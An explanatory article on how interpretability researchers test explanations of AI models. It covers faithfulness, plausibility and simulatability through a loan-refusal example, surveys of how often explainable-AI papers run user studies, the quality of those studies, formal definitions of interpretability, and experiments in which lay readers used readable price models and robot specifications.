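# How interpretability researchers test explanations: human judges, lay participants and published evidence

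## What it means to test an explanation

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs. Engineers make these models with a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes the rules of a neural network by hand, and a person who reads the finished numbers learns almost nothing from them. So researchers produce explanations, which are statements, pictures or simplified models that describe how an AI model gets from input to output. An explanation can be wrong, and even a correct one can be of no use to the person who receives it.

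In the simplest case, the model is its own explanation. A person can read a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs from top to bottom. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace this tradition to the regression models of the early nineteenth century. They also note that a model with hundreds of inputs or a deep tree contains too much to read.

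Larger models need a separate explanation. A heat map marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that most affect the output. A surrogate is a small, readable model that researchers fit to the large model's answers, either across all inputs or only near one input. A unit description uses words or pictures to show which inputs activate a single element of the network, such as a neuron. Recorded behaviour is the loosest kind of explanation, in which people watch a game-playing agent or read a language-model agent's transcript and form their own view of what it is doing.

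*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives information after the fact and may not reveal how the model works. In one of its examples, a second model describes a game-playing system's strategy in words. The developers trained this second model to reproduce what human players had said about their own play, so its explanations may sound right but have little to do with how the system chose its moves.

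### One refusal, four questions

Suppose a bank lets a model decide who gets a loan. A woman who earns 28,000 a year applies, the model refuses her, and the bank sends her the explanation "income below 30,000". Researchers could test this explanation in four ways. It is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces the people who read it. It improves simulatability if it makes people better at predicting what the model will do with other applicants. Researchers could also test whether it helps anyone do something, such as correct an error or apply again with more success.

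The answers can differ, for example, when the explanation is false. Suppose the model refuses everyone who lives in certain postal districts, where most people earn little, and never uses income itself.

A tester can check faithfulness without asking for anyone's opinion. She runs the application again with the income changed to 32,000 and everything else the same. If low income were the real reason, the refusal should become an approval. Here it does not, so the explanation fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls the general requirement independence, meaning that a check must be able to refute the explanation, or passing it means nothing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, likewise ask for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, as well as reproducible and predictive.

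Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something and will be wrong on some input, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, than to look for a single counterexample.

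Human judgement does measure plausibility. If a hundred people rated how convincing they found the bank's explanation, it would probably score well, because people expect lenders to care about income. The true explanation, "lives in district 14", might well score worse. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where the law is involved. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it.

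A creditor in the United States who refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of Regulation B, the federal rule on these notices, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) quote that wording in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and note that the requirement is meant to discourage discrimination, since creditors who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. That deterrent would be weaker if a lender could give a harmless reason instead of the true one.

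The false explanation does surprisingly well on simulatability. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the model refused the 400 who live in the districts in question and approved the other 600. Of those refused, 360 earn less than 30,000, as do 60 of those approved. A person who believes the explanation and predicts a refusal for every low earner will be right about 360 refusals and 540 approvals, or 90 per cent of cases. Guessing "approved" every time would be right in 60 per cent. The explanation therefore makes predictions much more accurate, as long as new applicants resemble the old ones.

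Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this task forward simulation and pair it with counterfactual simulation, in which a person identifies what would have to change in an input for the output to change. In a common variant, the person sees an altered input and predicts the new output. If each of the 360 low earners in those districts gets a raise to 32,000, our believer will predict "approved" for all of them and be wrong every time.

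Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tasks with 32 undergraduates and two small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified personal records by whether the person earned more than $50,000. The students predicted the network's outputs before and after receiving explanations, and the change in their accuracy measured what the explanations added. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases where the network was right and wrong, so that students couldn't score well just by working out the correct answer and assuming the network had given it.

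They tested five explanation methods and found only two clear gains. LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single input, raised accuracy on the personal records by about 11 percentage points, from an average of roughly 71 per cent. A method that shows the most similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual task by 9.5 points. The other changes could all have been due to chance, but the margins of error were around ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

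The students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed why the system made its decision. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that high ratings went with correct predictions, though a study of this size could have missed a weak relationship between plausibility and simulatability.

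An explanation's usefulness depends on the task, and it can be useful for reasons unrelated to its truth. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the maps that highlight words because they look sensible, distrust the ones that highlight punctuation, and make better decisions as a result, even though none of the maps reflects what the model computed.

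Shanklin and colleagues work through a credit example that shows the opposite failure. It uses a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors. Each factor's share is the effect of switching from the reference applicant's value to the refused applicant's, averaged over every possible order of switching the factors.

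In the example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by the full 4. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The two listed reasons are accurate, but they direct her away from the correction that would lower her score most. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for inspecting explanations, takes the same general view that faithfulness is necessary but does not guarantee that anyone can act on the explanation.

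### Who takes part in the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do. Nine years later, *XALIGN* still uses their vocabulary to classify its study with domain experts.

At the application-grounded level, experts do the real task. Loan officers at our bank would review actual refusals, some with the explanation and some without, and the tester would count how many mistaken refusals they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, since a colleague's note might help just as much. When experts are hard to get, they accept a shortened version of the task. These studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test what the system is for, and success in one is strong evidence.

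Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so lay participants with no training in machine learning or banking can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, or do the simulation tasks described above. The tester gets a larger group for less money, and can study general questions such as which explanations people can follow in a hurry. The choice of task matters as much as the choice of people, because picking the better of two explanations measures plausibility, while predicting the model's outputs measures simulatability. The term "user study" in a paper may refer to either.

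Functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher instead computes a proxy for human understanding, such as the number of rules in a list. Ward, in *Interpretability evaluation*, a guidance page from the University of York, gives the example of a decision tree's depth, assuming that users are already known to understand decision trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim set the same condition. They consider proxies most appropriate once somebody has shown, for instance in a human-grounded study, that people understand the class of model in question, though they make allowances for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Without the earlier study, a good score for shortness shows only that the explanation is short. "Refuse if income is below 30,000" is a list of one rule and would get the best possible score even if the bank actually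 decided by district.

Researchers disagree about how much of this testing needs people. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked that the test match the claim, so researchers who claim their method helps doctors should test it with doctors or on a closely related task.

### Why there is no agreed criterion

Explanations are hard to test partly because the word "interpretability" is unclear. Lipton noticed that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. After reading the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined, rather than that everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down. He found several separate ideas under transparency alone: a person might be able to step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each part of the model might have an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure might have known properties, such as always arriving at the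 same solution.

The popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is true of how the models are trained. It can be false of how they calculate an output, because a weighted sum of thousands of inputs is harder to step through than a compact network. Lipton concluded that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first define the term.

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which leaves open what counts as understandable. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, point out that this definition lacks mathematical rigour. They suggest that an all-purpose definition may be infeasible because the notion depends on the field and on who receives the explanation.

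Even with a shared definition, testers would usually have no ground truth to compare an explanation against. Molnar and colleagues observe that a model's predictions, by contrast, can be scored against the correct answers in the test data. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people for diabetes. Different methods give contradictory explanations for the same record, and there is no reliable way to check which is right against a known answer.

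In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network can reveal the true explanation. They used networks small enough to check the candidate explanations exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers looked for parts of the network that could do this computation alone. They also tested candidate algorithms built from simple logic gates, by checking whether changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

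Méloux and colleagues tested explanations of toy networks using the field's own tests, and even a perfect score did not single out one explanation. Many different parts of a network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, a single part could be interpreted in several ways, and two different algorithms both matched the network without error. They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with several.

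Measures of faithfulness also disagree with each other, and a change to the loan example shows how. Suppose the bank's model now refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000 or has recently defaulted on a debt, and the applicant has done both. Write s(x) for the model's score on her application x, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Shanklin and colleagues compare several measures, two of which are easy to state for a stated reason R:

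- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where a high value counts as faithful;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R), where a low value counts as faithful.

If we replace her income with that of an approved applicant, the model still refuses her because of the default, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible score. If we instead keep her income and remove the default, the model still refuses her, so sufficiency is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is the best possible score on that measure.

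Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that checks numerical importance scores, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to ambiguity in what an explanation claims, rather than to faulty measurement. "Income below 30,000" can mean that the refusal depended on her income, which is false here, or that her income was enough for a refusal, which is true. "Faithful" has no definite meaning until someone decides which claim the bank is making, and they argue that this choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. Their argument covers explanations that score or select the inputs to a single prediction. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem for explanations of language models, including explanations in words. It finds that researchers rely on proxies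 with different assumptions, that the verdicts vary across tasks and models, and that faithfulness remains "an open validation problem".

The people who receive the explanation also matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside hospital decision, which leaves little time for reading, with the work of a scientist who can study a model's outputs for days. They add that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. Ward suggests testing lay users on their trust in the system, while machine-learning experts may want to see the model itself.

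The applicant refused by the bank wants to know what would have got her the loan, so the best comparison for her is with somebody who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile on every factor, which Shanklin and colleagues consider less suitable for that purpose. An auditor looking for discrimination needs something different and would start by examining the postal districts.

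## How often interpretability claims are tested on people, and whether they need to be

One way to test a claim that a method makes AI models understandable to people is to give people its explanations and measure what they understand. Several groups have counted how often this is done in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops such methods. Their results range from none of the papers to about a third, and the share was below 1 per cent in the survey that covered the most papers.

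### A search of 18,254 papers

The low figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They measured what share of papers claiming to make AI understandable to humans support that claim with evidence from humans. Suh told her employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that the team had expected 40 per cent, or perhaps 30.

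The team spent three months with a research librarian designing a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. The search covered only titles and abstracts. It first looked for English-language papers, excluding review articles and workshop papers, that used the term "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". This produced 18,254 results, of which 253 also contained a phrase for human testing, such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "user interview".

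Three people with a background in the field scored each of these papers and settled their disagreements by discussion. They excluded 16 as off topic, such as papers that reviewed the field without presenting a method. Of the other 237, 128 had tested their explanations with people and 109 had not. Some of the 109 claimed that their method needed no experiment because it was explainable by design. Others compared their output with labels that people had written earlier, but Suh and colleagues did not count this as a test with people.

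These counts give two very different shares:

- 128 ÷ 18,254 = 0.7 per cent of all the papers in the search;
- 128 ÷ 237 = 54 per cent of the on-topic papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase for human testing.

The first share is probably too low. It counts the other 18,001 papers as untested, but the team did not read them and knew only that their titles and abstracts lacked certain phrases. An author can easily describe a user study in the body of a paper and leave it out of the abstract, especially if the paper is mainly about something else. User studies often appear in such papers. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 52 publications with user studies of heat maps, and in 27 of them the study was an addition to a paper about a new technique.

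The published search could also miss user studies because "user" or "human" had to come just before one of a short list of words, and "study" was not on the list. An abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 60 participants" would not have matched.

Suh and colleagues accept that their search may be inaccurate, but point out that even if the true number of tested papers were ten times higher, the share would be only 7 per cent. Two other counts suggest that they missed many papers. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), found 220 papers with user studies published by July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, in the position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025), analysed 607. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the share would be 3.3 per cent, nearly five times the original figure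 but still below 7. This is a rough guide, since the two collections probably overlap only in part.

The 54 per cent has the opposite problem, because papers entered that group when their abstracts mentioned something like a user evaluation, which made them more likely than most to contain one. Suh and colleagues describe the group as the papers that claim human explainability, but authors can make that claim without using any of the search phrases. The team's original question can't be answered with either share.

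### Surveys that looked inside the papers

Other researchers examined fewer papers more closely. In *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) examined the papers of one workshop on explainable AI. In *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, Wells and Bednarz (2021) reviewed attempts to explain reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward what to do in each situation. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) read the main text of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper.

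| Survey | Papers counted | Share tested with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miller and colleagues | 23 papers from a 2017 workshop | None |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 2014–2020 | 22% |
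| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on reinforcement learning, 2017–2019 | 32% (17 had no user test) |

The result for Miller and colleagues is as Suh and colleagues report it. Wells and Bednarz describe the same review slightly differently, saying it found that human experiments were "rare". Suh and colleagues add that only four of the 23 papers referred to relevant social science and only one built on it. Miller's criticism has since become well known. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues scored, 11 cited it, but five of those had no human evaluation.

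Much of the difference between 0.7 and 22 per cent comes from how the researchers looked for user studies. Nauta and colleagues found their papers by words in the title and then read them, so they could count a user study that the abstract left out. They also divided by 312 papers that all introduced a method, where a reader would expect a test, while Suh and colleagues divided by every paper with the right keywords. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some of these papers use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a broad test on people.

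The smallest surveys also give the least stable percentages. If two or three more papers in a group of 25 had included a user study, the share with user studies would rise by about ten percentage points. The papers Miller surveyed all came from a workshop, where researchers often present early work, while Suh and colleagues excluded workshop papers.

The two surveys in the table covered different conferences, so they don't show that user studies at major conferences fell by half between Nauta's period and 2023–2024. Nauta and colleagues found that the share stayed at around 20 per cent from year to year. The 11 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked their language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88 per cent). The survey had twenty different questions, so the sample probably included the one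 about user studies only once or twice.

For papers at large machine-learning conferences, a tenth to a fifth is therefore a better estimate than 1 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which their survey did not cover.

Even by this higher estimate, most methods have not been tested on people, and many have had little other testing. Nauta and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that the authors may have picked because they look reasonable. The bank in the previous section could do the same by showing three refused applicants with low incomes beside the explanation "income below 30,000". Another 58 per cent of the papers measured at least one property of their explanations, and some of these also had a user study. Only 23 per cent of the user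 studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers, involved experts in the field of application.

### The quality of the user studies

When researchers do run user studies, the way they run them often makes the results hard to interpret. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the studies in the 607 papers they examined were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations and bore little resemblance to real users and applications. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations.

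The last two omissions matter a great deal. Suppose the bank gives its explanations to loan officers, and the officers catch 70 per cent of the mistaken refusals. Without a baseline group that sees no explanations, nobody can tell whether the officers would have caught as many anyway. Even if the group with explanations does better than the baseline group, the reason may be that a box of text made them look at each case again. To test this, the bank could show a third group a placebo explanation, such as "the model compared this application with earlier ones", which is true of every application and so gives no information about any particular one. If that group does as well as the group with real explanations, the content of the real explanations made no difference.

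Some papers do not report who took part. Of the 128 papers with human tests that Suh and colleagues identified, 13 gave no number of participants and three gave only an approximate one. Many did not report the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, so a reader cannot rule out that the authors asked their colleagues. Wells and Bednarz found the same problem in reinforcement learning, where three papers with user tests left out details such as the number of participants, where they came from or whether they knew anything about machine learning. The studies that gave numbers ranged from three experts to 191 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

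The questions could also be weak. Suh and colleagues report that participants in many papers answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought an explanation was explainable. In others, participants chose between the paper's own explanation and a plainly worse one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Questions like these measure plausibility at best, and the second kind strongly favors the paper's own method.

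Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers, nearly all from 2018 or later, to see how many people took part and how far researchers generalised from them. They looked for any reason for the sample size that researchers had considered before collecting data, including a limited budget, and found none in 194 papers (88 per cent). Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

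Suppose that 60 per cent of people can predict the bank's decision on an application without the explanation, and 70 per cent can with it. If each participant judges one application, a researcher needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 20 people in each group, the chance is about 10 per cent, so the researcher would usually miss a real benefit. Asking each participant about many applications reduces the number of people required, but the researcher still has to calculate that number.

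Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 127 of those 150 gave no reason for their sample size. Papers with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples. Peters and Carman counted a paper as drawing a broad conclusion if it had even one sweeping sentence in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, so some of the 150 may only have been worded loosely in one place and more carefully elsewhere. Loose wording could still mislead someone who reads only the abstract into thinking that a method works for everybody.

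These findings suggest that more user studies alone would probably not help much. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that researchers adopted user studies quickly and without clear guidelines, and that the results are confusing and hard to compare. It still describes user studies as indispensable for judging whether explanations are informative and usable.

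### The case for testing on people

Pičulin and colleagues argue that explainable AI exists to meet the needs of society, so user studies are key to finding out how useful a method is. They think the field relies too heavily on computed proxies. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation has value only if its recipients can understand it and act on it.

Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to an untested drug. A company may have sound biological reasons to expect a drug to work, and good results in mice, but it would not sell the drug without clinical trials. They also warn against relying on the people who helped design a method, citing earlier work in which experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood explanation methods they had helped create.

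The drug comparison suits claims about usefulness, because usefulness depends on what happens to the user. It suits claims about faithfulness less well, because whether the bank's model used income or postal district is a fact about the model. Even if every applicant understood the notice perfectly, the reason it gives, "income below 30,000", could still be false.

Some advocates of testing on people make exceptions. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that promise to be useful to somebody, but exempt research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues also exempt scientific discovery, arguing that experts can check the discovered principles directly. They suppose that such work is a small minority of the field.

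The share of work that doesn't need testing on people may no longer be small at the main machine-learning conferences. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 19 per cent of papers dealt with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside a network. Concept-based explanations accounted for 31 per cent, including work on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split a model's internal activations into many features, with only a few active at once. The two groups overlap, and not all of this work would qualify for the exemption. Researchers who describe a mechanism inside a model and also claim that the description will help auditors need to test that claim with auditors.

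### The case for testing without people

Nauta and colleagues collect the objections to user studies. The most serious is that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so the methods that describe the network most accurately can score poorly in a user study. A related problem is that a person who looks only at a strange explanation cannot tell whether the method is faulty or accurately reflects something strange the model has learned.

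Both objections apply to studies that ask people for their opinion of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues instead want studies that measure whether explanations help people do a task better. An explanation can't do well in such a study just by pleasing people, but the study still doesn't establish faithfulness, since even the bank's false explanation improved predictions of the model's decisions. A researcher claiming that an explanation is both true and useful needs an experiment on the model as well as one on people.

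The other objections are practical. User studies take time and money, critics say that crowd platforms pay their workers poorly, and other researchers can rarely replicate the results. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test on people. Testing too early may also lead researchers to abandon a good idea before they have developed it.

Suh and colleagues also answer the complaint that human participants are biased and hard to sample well. They point out that researchers measure accuracy on standard datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet, even though these have the same problems. This is a fair answer to the complaint about bias, but it does little to address the cost of testing on people, which matters most to a researcher who has to choose among thousands of versions of a method.

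### Measuring interpretability from a formal definition

With a formal definition of interpretability, a computer could measure it, which would avoid the cost of testing on people. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) develops such a definition. It starts from an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to reason, and sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable to this user.

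The first condition is that the model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. Let *h*(*z*) be the degree to which the user thinks that a concept applies to a case *z*, and let *c*(*z*) be the model's score for the same concept. Take any change *g* that always makes the concept apply more strongly in the user's view:

*h*(*g*·*z*) > *h*(*z*) for every case *z*.

The same change must then raise the model's score, however slightly, so that *c*(*g*·*z*) > *c*(*z*). For example, if a loan officer thinks that extra debt always makes an applicant more "heavily indebted", extra debt must also raise the model's score for that concept.

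The second condition is that the concepts determine the output, so the model's decision must stay the same if every concept in the vocabulary keeps its value. The bank's model would fail this condition if the vocabulary covered only income and debt, because a move to another postal district could turn an approval into a refusal. The third condition is that the model combines concepts only in ways the user can follow. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which can be well defined and still too long for any human to process.

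The formal approach turns each condition into a mathematical constraint. A computer can then measure how far an existing model violates the constraint, or engineers can design a model that satisfies it for every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data. This guarantee is the best argument for the approach, because a user study can cover only a small sample of inputs.

However, the guarantee depends on how the user is described. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular user and acknowledge that different assumptions about the user lead to different theories. A proof can show that a model is interpretable for someone who understands "heavily indebted" in a certain way and can follow rules with up to seven conditions, but not that the bank's loan officers fit that description. Someone has to find that out from the officers. They can then reuse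 the answer for each new model that requires the same understanding and skill, so the formal approach could still make a great many user studies unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim set much the same condition for computed proxies.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. They would treat the usefulness of a property such as shortness or stability as a hypothesis about a particular task. Researchers would first test with people whether explanations that score better on the property improve performance on the task. If they do, the score can stand in for people in later comparisons, though Moshkovitz and colleagues say it cannot replace them completely. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about research with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, likewise criticises researchers for now testing explanations against every criterion they can think of that is unrelated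 to a task.

There is some evidence that practitioners lack measures they can rely on. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only 35 per cent had used quantitative metrics, and 12 per cent (four people) had run a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. That is plausible, but the survey was small and did not test it.

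Their proposal would also require many new studies with people before it reduced the need for them. A score that predicts whether loan officers catch mistaken refusals may not predict whether applicants can work out what to change, so each task would need its own study. Very few researchers have run studies with the people who would do such tasks, as the 16 or so papers in Nauta's survey show.

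## Models said to be readable by design, given to readers

Some researchers build models that people are supposed to be able to read without a separate explanation. Faithfulness is hardly in doubt for these models, because people read the model itself. But people may still misread it, or read it correctly and make no better decisions. A few studies have tested this by giving such models to readers.

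### Predicting the price of a flat

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 lay participants, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated what flats on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear regression model, which is a weighted sum of a flat's features. Everyone saw the same eight features of each flat, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway. The simpler of two models used only two of them:

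price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For a flat with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $840,000.

The researchers split participants into five groups. Two groups had the two-feature model and two had a model that used all eight features. For each model, one group saw the weights and the other saw only the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two models gave the same price for every flat but one, so differences between the four groups with a model almost always had to come from how the researchers presented it.

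They also preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This stops researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the favourable ones. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. The researchers used a pilot study to choose this number, aiming for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. Most of the papers Peters and Carman reviewed gave no such reason for their sample size.

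Each participant practised on ten flats and then judged twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than anyone else, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made the worst guesses of the four groups, worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but their second experiment gave the same result.

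On ordinary flats, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's price. The researchers expected people to stay closer to a model with two visible features than to one with eight hidden features, but found no clear difference. Given the size of the experiment, a large benefit from the two-feature model is unlikely. People who saw that model did report more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

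**Noticing the model's mistakes.** The last two flats were unusual. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it overprices small flats with many bathrooms. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature model prices at $1,516,000. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The other flat was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. For this flat, the groups did not clearly differ in how far they moved from the model's price.

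A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all the prices by ten in case the high cost of New York property had confused people. The results were much the same.

The result about mistakes matters most because people check a model's decisions mainly to catch its mistakes. When the model is right, they can just copy its answer. In the loan example, an officer who knows the formula by heart but misses mistaken refusals is of little use to the bank. People predicted the two-feature model with visible weights most accurately, yet seeing the weights made them less likely to correct a large error. A good simulatability score is therefore not evidence that people can oversee a model.

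Seeing the workings did not always do harm. In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the price of every flat before they heard about the model, and could then revise their estimates. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The simple visible model again had no clear advantage over the complex hidden one. But this time, people who saw the workings were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. They may have noticed the odd combination of rooms while making their first estimate, before they saw the formula.

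The fourth experiment tested this idea with 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Half saw a warning in red when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated prices, this time on both of the unusual flats. With the warning, seeing the formula made no clear difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the workings probably overloaded people with information. That fits the results, but the two-feature formula contains only three numbers, which isn't much to take in. The warning may also have removed the difference by pointing out the problem to everyone. The evidence that a visible formula can make people miss errors is stronger than the evidence about why.

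The participants were lay people doing one task with one kind of model, for a fixed payment regardless of accuracy. Experts with more at stake might read more carefully. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that a readable model let them design the unusual flats, because they could see from its formula that it overvalued bathrooms. They were studying the whole model and looking for inputs that would make it fail, whereas participants had a particular flat to price. A readable model may be more useful to an auditor than to someone deciding cases one by one.

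### Checking the rules for a robot

In robotics, a formal specification is a set of conditions, written in mathematical logic, that a robot's plan must satisfy. Signal temporal logic (STL), one language for writing such specifications, adds time to ordinary logic. The formula G[0,20](speed < 2), for example, requires the speed to stay below 2 from time 0 to time 20. With F in place of G, the formula would require the speed to be below 2 for at least one moment in that period.

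Researchers often call formal specifications interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None of the papers had tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

Their own experiment had 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Each question showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans. Participants chose one of three answers:

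- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

Each participant answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60. As an incentive, participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorer won another $25.

On average they got 13.6 of the 30 questions right, or 45 per cent. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

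Participants did lean towards that answer. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications and wrong for specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a specification requires a blue player to fetch the flag within 20 steps but contains no condition about red players. A reader can easily imagine a plan that satisfies it and wins, but to answer correctly, they have to look for one that satisfies it and runs into a red player. In a real safety check, this habit would lead people to approve dangerous specifications.

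The notation was not the only obstacle. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English text, but the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the three. People can know what every symbol means and still fail to work out what a set of rules allows. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite, students on a formal specification course, who used a different specification language, were right 89 per cent of the time about what symbols meant, but only 63 per cent of the time about incomplete operations.

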